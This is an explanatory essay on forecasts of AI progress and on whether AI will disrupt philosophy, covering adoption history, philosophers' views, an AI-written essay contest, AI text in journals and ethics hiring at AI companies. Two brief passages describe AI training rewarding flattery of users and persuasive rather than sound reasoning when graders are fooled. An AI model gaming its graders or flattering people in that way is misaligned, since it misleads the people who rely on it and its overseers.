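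Waymo's history is a weaker guide to AI that works on a computer. Someone has to build every car and prepare for every new city, and a single error can kill. A car that needs a person watching the road saves almost no labour, so self-driving taxis were worth little until they were nearly perfect. A programmer can use AI that is often wrong, because she can test its code before anyone relies on it. Researchers at OpenAI were using coding agents daily within months.

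The AI Futures Project also questions what the 20 years of development show. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or 20 hours of practice, so the long wait may mostly reflect how much experience Waymo's software needed. AI that learned as efficiently as a person would avoid most of that wait. Alexander estimates that regulation delayed Waymo by only about five years. But a five-year delay would still keep an AI doctor that was ready in 2028 out of use until 2033. In fields where mistakes are dangerous and hard to reverse, AI adoption will probably look more like it has in driving than in programming.

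### Which history is the right guide

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disagreements about whether AI will transform society are often mainly about history. They call the two camps transformationalists and sceptics. The camps differ over whether a machine can be intelligent at all, but also over how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict and what shape technological progress takes.

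Many transformationalists see progress as one accelerating curve. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but argues that the next one takes over and rises more steeply, so progress as a whole stays exponential. The idea predates computers. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams found that coal extraction kept doubling and derived a general law of acceleration. He later applied it to human thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

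Adams's failure doesn't show that METR's trend will fail too, since coal extraction is a far worse measure of thought than task length is of AI's ability. But both forecasts need a reason to expect the trend to continue, and a longer run of data doesn't provide one. The sceptics' comparison with electricity has the same weakness. Electricity took 40 years to raise productivity, but whether AI will take as long depends on whether it is more like a motor or a new employee, and benchmark scores don't show which.

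Narayanan and Kapoor call their position a worldview. They argue that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt it, because they predict slow effects even if AI improves quickly. Their argument is consistent, but it means that no result in mathematics or programming could be evidence against their position.

Fisher and Severini wrote before the measurements of 2026, and some of the dispute is more technical than they acknowledge. For instance, METR could investigate inside a company whether AI is speeding up AI development. Adoption can be measured too, and software companies may settle part of the argument first. If AI can do an engineer's whole job by 2028 and companies replace most of their engineers within a year or two, the spread of electricity was a poor guide to the spread of AI. If they still employ about as many engineers in 2033, the obstacles to adoption are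 strong even where regulators hardly intervene.

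## Whether philosophy will be disrupted as soon

Some philosophers expect AI to disrupt their field within a few years. Some of them think AI will do philosophy at least as well as the best philosophers. Others think it will upset people's ideas about minds, responsibility and moral status, and force decisions about them. AI could match the best philosophers soon only if it keeps improving quickly and its success in mathematics and programming carries over to a subject where nobody can check the answers. Whether AI upsets people's ideas depends much less on forecasts being right, because AI that people already use raises many of the questions.

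### From research tools to AI philosophers

*Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, a 2023 paper by Clay and Ontiveros, argues that AI tools could matter as much to philosophy as the invention of writing. Writing freed philosophers from relying on memory and let them argue with people they would never meet. AI tools could summarise a whole literature, answer an objection as a follower of Plato would, or translate an argument into formal logic. Clay and Ontiveros had especially high hopes for a tool that would record how thousands of philosophical claims bear on each other. A philosopher could use it to see, for example, that a view about language supports a particular view in ethics. They deliberately left out AI that would do philosophy by itself.

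In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) writes that he and Ontiveros "were not bullish enough". Both now work in the AI and software industry, and by November 2026 they were building a prototype called Pensatura, in which many AI processes look up sources, develop arguments and raise objections. For each argument, Pensatura records the premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, so that either can be challenged in a later inquiry. Where it can put an argument into formal logic, it checks the argument with the proof-checking program Lean. Clay wants Pensatura to challenge the best philosophers, beginning with ethical and other philosophical questions about AI research.

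Building the system changed Clay's mind, but he is also looking for funding. He asks philosophers to help work out what would count as success, so there is no agreed standard yet for judging how close Pensatura is to its aim.

In *AI for Philosophy* (2026), David Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, makes a more modest argument that doesn't depend on AI getting any better. He notes that philosophical questions depend on one another. To answer a question about the nature of time, a philosopher may need to take a position on language, knowledge and physics. One person can follow only a few of these connections, but AI agents could search all the relevant debates, put published theories into formal terms and look for counterexamples. If a theory has eight principles, each with five reasonable formal versions, there are 5^8, or about 390,000, combinations to test for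 contradictions, which is far too many for a person but manageable for a computer.

Philosophers can always try more combinations and counterexamples, so those who can pay for more computing power should get better results. Strohmaier therefore expects philosophy to become "capital-intensive", with AI driving a significant part of the research. He expects the most progress in decision theory, formal theories of knowledge and the parts of metaphysics that philosophers can state as axioms, because a computer can check much of that work. In other areas, he thinks AI could at least work out which combinations of views a reasonable person could hold.

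He also concedes that AI's philosophical writing is often atrocious and tends to dwell on minor technical points, and that he knows of no well-documented case in which AI has solved a philosophical problem. His argument makes it likely that AI will soon be useful in formal philosophy, but gives much less reason to expect it to surpass philosophers in ethics or political philosophy.

### What AI can do in philosophy now

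Philosophers disagree about how good current AI is at philosophy. Jonathan Weisberg, who co-founded the journal *Ergo*, thinks that AI with a little human guidance can produce in a few hours "the kind of papers that make up 95% of what we publish". Justin Weinberg, who edits the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes this remark in *The Future Currency of Achievement in Human Philosophy* (2026) but adds that, as far as he knows, AI is not yet producing excellent philosophy. Both could be right if most published papers are competent but not excellent.

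Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger who wrote *Can AI do philosophy?* as a visiting scholar at Forethought, rates AI lower than Weisberg does. The essay puts AI's answers to philosophical questions below the level of PhD students but above that of most undergraduates. Part of the difference is probably that Weisberg describes AI guided by a philosopher.

In August 2026, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. The journal's editor called the publication an experiment. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. He says in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he worked with Claude as "a heavy-handed supervisor" works with a PhD student. The example shows that Claude can write most of a publishable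 article under an expert's direction, but not that it could have chosen a thesis worth defending.

A few small studies have also tested what AI can do. Louis Vervoort and Vitaly Nikolaev's *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested chatbots on neuron diagrams, which philosophers use to study causation. In a typical diagram, neuron A makes neuron E fire and also blocks neuron B, which would otherwise have made E fire. A seems to be the cause, yet E would have fired without it, so the simplest test of causation (whether the effect would have happened anyway) gives the wrong answer. The paper found that chatbots could correctly identify causes even in cases that experts hotly dispute. But if experts dispute a case, an answer can only be correct according to a particular theory, and Vervoort and Nikolaev had to propose their own definition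 of a cause to assess the answers.

*A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) describes a study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years. In interviews, the scholars first resisted AI, then used it as a tool, and later argued that it could not really do philosophy because it lacks understanding, a body and responsibility for what it says. Yet when they rated anonymous answers, they credited AI's answers with kinds of originality usually associated with human philosophers. They may have been raising their standards as AI met them, as Weinberg suggests, or using AI may have made them think harder about what philosophy is. An original answer to a question is much easier to produce than an original paper, and 16 people are too few to represent the profession.

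A contest now under way should provide better evidence. Entrants could submit up to three original essays written mainly by AI, each with a report on how they produced it. The organisers, Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley of the National University of Singapore, want to measure AI's philosophical ability in a way that other philosophers can inspect, according to Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*. The prizes, funded by Forethought, are $6,000 for the best three essays and up to $5,000 for creative methods. The judges include the prominent philosophers David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. Entries closed on 31 October, and the results are due at the end of January 2027.

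The contest will show how good AI's best philosophical essays are when people try hard to get them, but not whether the judges would have preferred them to human essays, since all the entries are mainly AI's work. The reports on methods may be more informative than the essays. If the winners relied on tricks to fix faults that companies will soon remove, AI's philosophy should improve without special effort.

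### Whether philosophy has answers to find

In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, a post on the blog Leiter Reports, retired philosophy professor Dan Kaufman argues that AI enthusiasts misunderstand what philosophy is for, an objection that better AI would not answer. He says they treat philosophy as a way of accumulating truths, so it doesn't matter who or what finds them. But philosophers, he says, have disagreed about every major question for millennia, and theories that somebody has "soundly refuted" keep coming back. Kaufman thinks philosophy is closer to literature. It expresses a particular person's outlook, depends on feelings that AI doesn't have, and takes place as an exchange between people.

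In reply, one reader of the blog pointed out that the lack of agreement is partly an illusion, because questions stop counting as philosophy once they are settled. Philosophers used to ask whether matter consists of atoms and whether the universe had a beginning, and both questions now belong to physics. Another reader, A.B. Jimenez-Cordero, argued that philosophers accumulate results even when they never agree on a theory. For example, they know which objections defenders of each theory of mind have to answer. Finding such objections largely means trying many combinations of claims and counterexamples, which AI should do very well.

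Oliver Laas takes a position between these two. In *filosoofia automatiseerimisest*, a commentary for Estonian public broadcasting, he accepts that AI might solve some philosophical problems, but notes that philosophers also create problems and new ways of understanding the world. He thinks the source of an answer can matter too. If ChatGPT writes that the purpose of life is pleasure, it is following patterns in its training data. When the ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus wrote the same thing, he was drawing on his experience of human life, which gives human readers some hope that his advice will work for them.

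Kaufman argues persuasively that people would keep doing philosophy. Computers have been better than people at chess for decades, and people still enjoy playing each other. But his argument is a weak defence of philosophy as a profession. Universities pay philosophers partly for their published arguments, and an AI that produced better ones would be a serious competitor even if it had no outlook to express.

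The lack of agreement would also make it hard to tell when AI had overtaken philosophers. When OpenAI released its mathematical results in October, mathematicians could see which famous problems it had solved. Crooked Timber's *On the demise of Contemporary Professional Mathematics* (2026) points out that professional philosophers have no agreed list of important open questions. An AI could write an excellent defence of free will in 2028, and philosophers might still disagree about its quality in 2035.

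### Whether skill at checkable work carries over

The short forecasts rest mostly on progress in programming and mathematics, where software can check a model's answers during reinforcement learning. A mathematician who works in AI explained in a comment on Kaufman's post that this doesn't work for philosophy because no program can grade a philosophical argument. Companies can use a second model as the judge, but as far as the mathematician knows, this helps only a little, because models are about as good at judging informal writing as they are at producing it.

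Some evidence suggests that philosophical skill improves anyway. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) compares how well different models judge philosophical arguments, using one person's ratings as the standard. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company (GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1, for example), and larger models did better than smaller ones. Newer models improved even though companies train them to please users and to avoid questioning widely accepted ideas, which could have made them worse at this task. The results show that the models' judgement moved closer to one person's, but not how good it was. In METR's November tests, models still scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

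Bentham's Bulldog gives a more general argument for transfer. Evolution made people good at reasoning because that helped them survive and reproduce. They then used the same ability to do philosophy, even though evolution never selected for true beliefs about the nature of time or knowledge. An AI trained to reason well about science and mathematics might gain philosophical ability in the same way. If it did, progress could be fast, because philosophy rarely needs experiments, so an AI could in principle check an argument as soon as it had written it.

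However, reasoning well may only make beliefs consistent with each other. Suppose two AIs reason perfectly, but one starts from the intuition that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, and the other from the intuition that the best action is whatever saves the most lives. Each could work out a consistent moral theory, and neither would have a reason to adopt the other's. Two mathematical provers who start from the same axioms can't both be right if they reach opposite conclusions, but in ethics people disagree about the axioms themselves.

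Another worry is that an AI without consciousness might miss something philosophers need to know, such as what pain is like. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AI has already picked up many human intuitions from what people have written, including that pointless intense pain is bad. Laas and Kaufman would probably say that repeating an intuition is different from having one.

Bentham's Bulldog also describes two ways to train AI without an automatic check. One is an "escalating ladder", which relies on the fact that people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write. Philosophers could grade an AI on its reasoning until it was somewhat better than they were. That AI would then grade its successor, and so on. Suppose each grader can recognise work up to 10% better than its own, on some invented scale of quality. After ten rounds, the newest AI would be about 2.6 times as good as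 the philosophers. But if the margin halves every round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the AI will never be more than about 21% better than they were.

The ladder therefore depends on how far the ability to judge philosophy exceeds the ability to produce it. The mathematician thinks the two are about equal in current models, in which case an AI couldn't train a successor better at philosophy than itself. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI reviewer found many of the faults in the agents' papers but couldn't distinguish the serious ones from the trivial. Graders can also mistake persuasive writing for good reasoning, and each round of training would then make the next AI more persuasive without improving its reasoning.

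The other method comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. A company would train several AIs to form beliefs in different ways, for example by giving more weight to simple theories or to intuitions about particular cases. It would then test them on questions with known answers, in fields such as physics and forecasting, and trust the one that did best on philosophy questions too. But two AIs might predict elections and experiments equally well while treating moral intuitions quite differently, and the company couldn't use the test to choose between them.

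Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could eventually build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, but does not predict when. They think it more likely that AI will get closer to the right answers than people do. These are optimistic views about what is possible, but they don't support a date of 2028 or 2029.

Someone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) soon needs a further reason to expect a superhuman philosopher soon. Suppose a forecaster thinks SAR has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and that, if it does, AI has a 30% chance of surpassing the best philosophers within a year. The chance of both is 15%. The 30% is invented, but a figure close to 100% would be unreasonable when models do so much better at tasks a computer can check than at tasks it can't.

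A forecast of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) presumably covers philosophy, because TED-AI is defined as AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But a forecaster who expects TED-AI within a year of SAR has already assumed that skill spreads from AI research to nearly everything else, so the forecast can't be evidence for that assumption.

Companies have put little effort into training models for philosophy, so current weakness at it is not strong evidence against transfer either. Strohmaier notes that nobody has specialised current systems for new philosophical ideas. If companies decided good philosophical judgement was worth paying for, it might improve quickly. The two best signs of transfer over the next year would be a strong set of essays in the contest and models that match experts at judging arguments that are new to the models.

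### Philosophy journals

AI can disrupt philosophical publishing with merely competent papers. Maximilian Noichl, a researcher at Utrecht University, estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some help from AI, according to Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026). He ran a sample of 11,957 papers through MELD, a program that detects AI-written text. He set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of papers from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT's release.

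If 12% is the share of papers that MELD flagged, false alarms account for less than one percentage point of it. In its developers' tests, MELD detected 99.7% of AI texts at this threshold, which would make the true share about 11%. Noichl suspects that MELD detects text from the newest models less reliably. If it caught only 80% of the AI-assisted papers, the true share would be about 14%. He set out to count every kind of AI help, including translation and polishing, so the figure doesn't show how many papers got their ideas from AI.

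More submissions could also overwhelm journals. For example, a journal that receives 600 papers a year and sends each to two referees needs 1,200 referees' reports. If AI makes papers so quick to write that submissions triple, it will need 3,600. If it still publishes 30 papers a year, its acceptance rate will fall from 5% to 1.7%. Editors would probably reject more papers without review, and they would have to decide after a quick look, when fluent AI writing is hardest to tell from good philosophy.

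*Philosophy & Public Affairs* banned AI-authored content later in August, after philosophers had discussed Goldstein's article, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*. The journal now has to decide how much AI assistance counts as authorship, which a detector can't determine.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends treating human and AI papers differently even when the words are identical. In *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026), he argues that readers need evidence about which arguments are worth their time, and that an expert's decision to write a text provides some. If one in five papers by professional philosophers is worth reading closely, but only one in 50 by AI is, a reader with time for ten papers can expect two good ones from philosophers and probably none from AI. This is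 a good reason to be selective now, but it would no longer apply if AI papers became as likely to be worth reading as philosophers' papers.

Weisberg would be glad if the journals disappeared. He complains of slow decisions and lazy referees, and thinks philosophers could share their work and respond to it without journals. But universities also use publications to decide whom to hire and promote. Weinberg discusses one possible replacement for publications, the "deep talk," which the mathematician Wes Pegden has proposed for mathematics. The speaker must be able to reconstruct any detail of a proof without help but need not have written it, so the talk would reward understanding over authorship. Weinberg doubts that philosophers would accept the same test for their own subject.

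This kind of disruption has already started and would continue even if AI stopped improving now. It is a problem for the philosophy profession, but we can infer little from it about when AI will have important philosophical ideas.

### Questions that today's AI already raises

Tobias Rees, who runs a studio that combines philosophy, art and technology, thinks AI has already deeply disrupted philosophy. He argues in *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture* that since the 1630s, people have seen themselves as having intelligence and an inner life, in contrast to machines, which only followed fixed rules. Ideas such as creativity, freedom and agency grew out of that contrast. Older AI programs fitted it because they could do only what engineers had written into them. Current models learn from data and handle new situations, without being alive or, as far as Rees can tell, having a mind in the traditional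 sense. He concludes that the old division between people and machines no longer works.

His argument doesn't depend on a forecast of AGI, but it assumes that current AI is intelligent. When the interviewer mentions people who doubt this, Rees replies that their doubt usually comes from a defensive wish to keep humans special. That motive may explain why some people doubt it, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and thought are. Two people can watch the same model solve the same problem and disagree about whether it is reasoning or pattern matching.

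Experts disagree too. Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) notes that the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks, with two colleagues from machine learning and linguistics, answer yes. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has argued that AI is not conscious. Slow Boring's *Nobody knows what they're talking about on A.I. consciousness* objects that Chiang never explains what consciousness is. Similarly, facts about ducks can't prove that a duck is a dinosaur without an account of what makes an animal a dinosaur.

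Functionalism, a well-known account of the mind, holds that a mind is whatever does what a mind does, so a computer that did everything a brain does would have one. The Slow Boring post favours this account but concludes that current chatbots don't quite qualify as minds, partly because their memory works so differently from a person's. On this view, a change in how chatbots remember things could matter more to the debate than the arrival of AGI, though neither would matter to someone who thinks consciousness requires a living body.

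AI companies have to settle some ethical questions before philosophers agree on them, such as whether a chatbot may tell a comforting lie, and their decisions affect millions of people. Humphreys (2026) reports in *Why you should quit the coding job and retrain as a philosopher* that AI companies are hiring philosophers to help train their models to reason and behave ethically. Amanda Askell, a philosophy graduate, works on Claude's character at Anthropic. Humphreys also notes that OpenAI had not replaced its head of ethics, who had left, although the company said ethical considerations were deeply embedded in its work. So AI may be increasing demand for some philosophers while making their journals harder to run.

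Some of the questions concern AI that doesn't exist yet, and philosophers disagree about whether they are worth working on in advance. Seth Lazar, an associate editor of *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, defends this work in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He accepts that nobody can predict how society will turn out, but argues that philosophers can ask what risks and opportunities a plausible extension of current AI would bring to a society like today's. He calls the range of futures people can understand this way the "technological horizon".

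Lazar's best example is discrimination by software that makes decisions about people. Researchers showed early on that such software would be biased if companies used it carelessly, and proposed ways to reduce the bias. Lazar believes their work is partly why the harm has so far been smaller than they feared. If he is right, philosophers can be useful before a technology is widespread, though it is hard to know how much harm there would have been without the warnings.

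Transformative AI is harder to prepare for, but Lazar thinks philosophers can do so if it resembles current AI and arrives in a world like the present one, and he expects both. They could start by identifying the assumptions it would make false. Political theories usually assume that people are roughly equal in their abilities and that each person is a single individual. If an AI counted as a person and could make a million copies of itself overnight, a rule as basic as one person, one vote would stop making sense.

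These more radical questions do depend on when transformative AI arrives, but an early date makes Lazar's case stronger. AI that transforms society in 2029 will probably be a close descendant of the models philosophers can study now. If transformative AI takes until 2050, the technology and society may have changed so much that most of today's preparation is useless.
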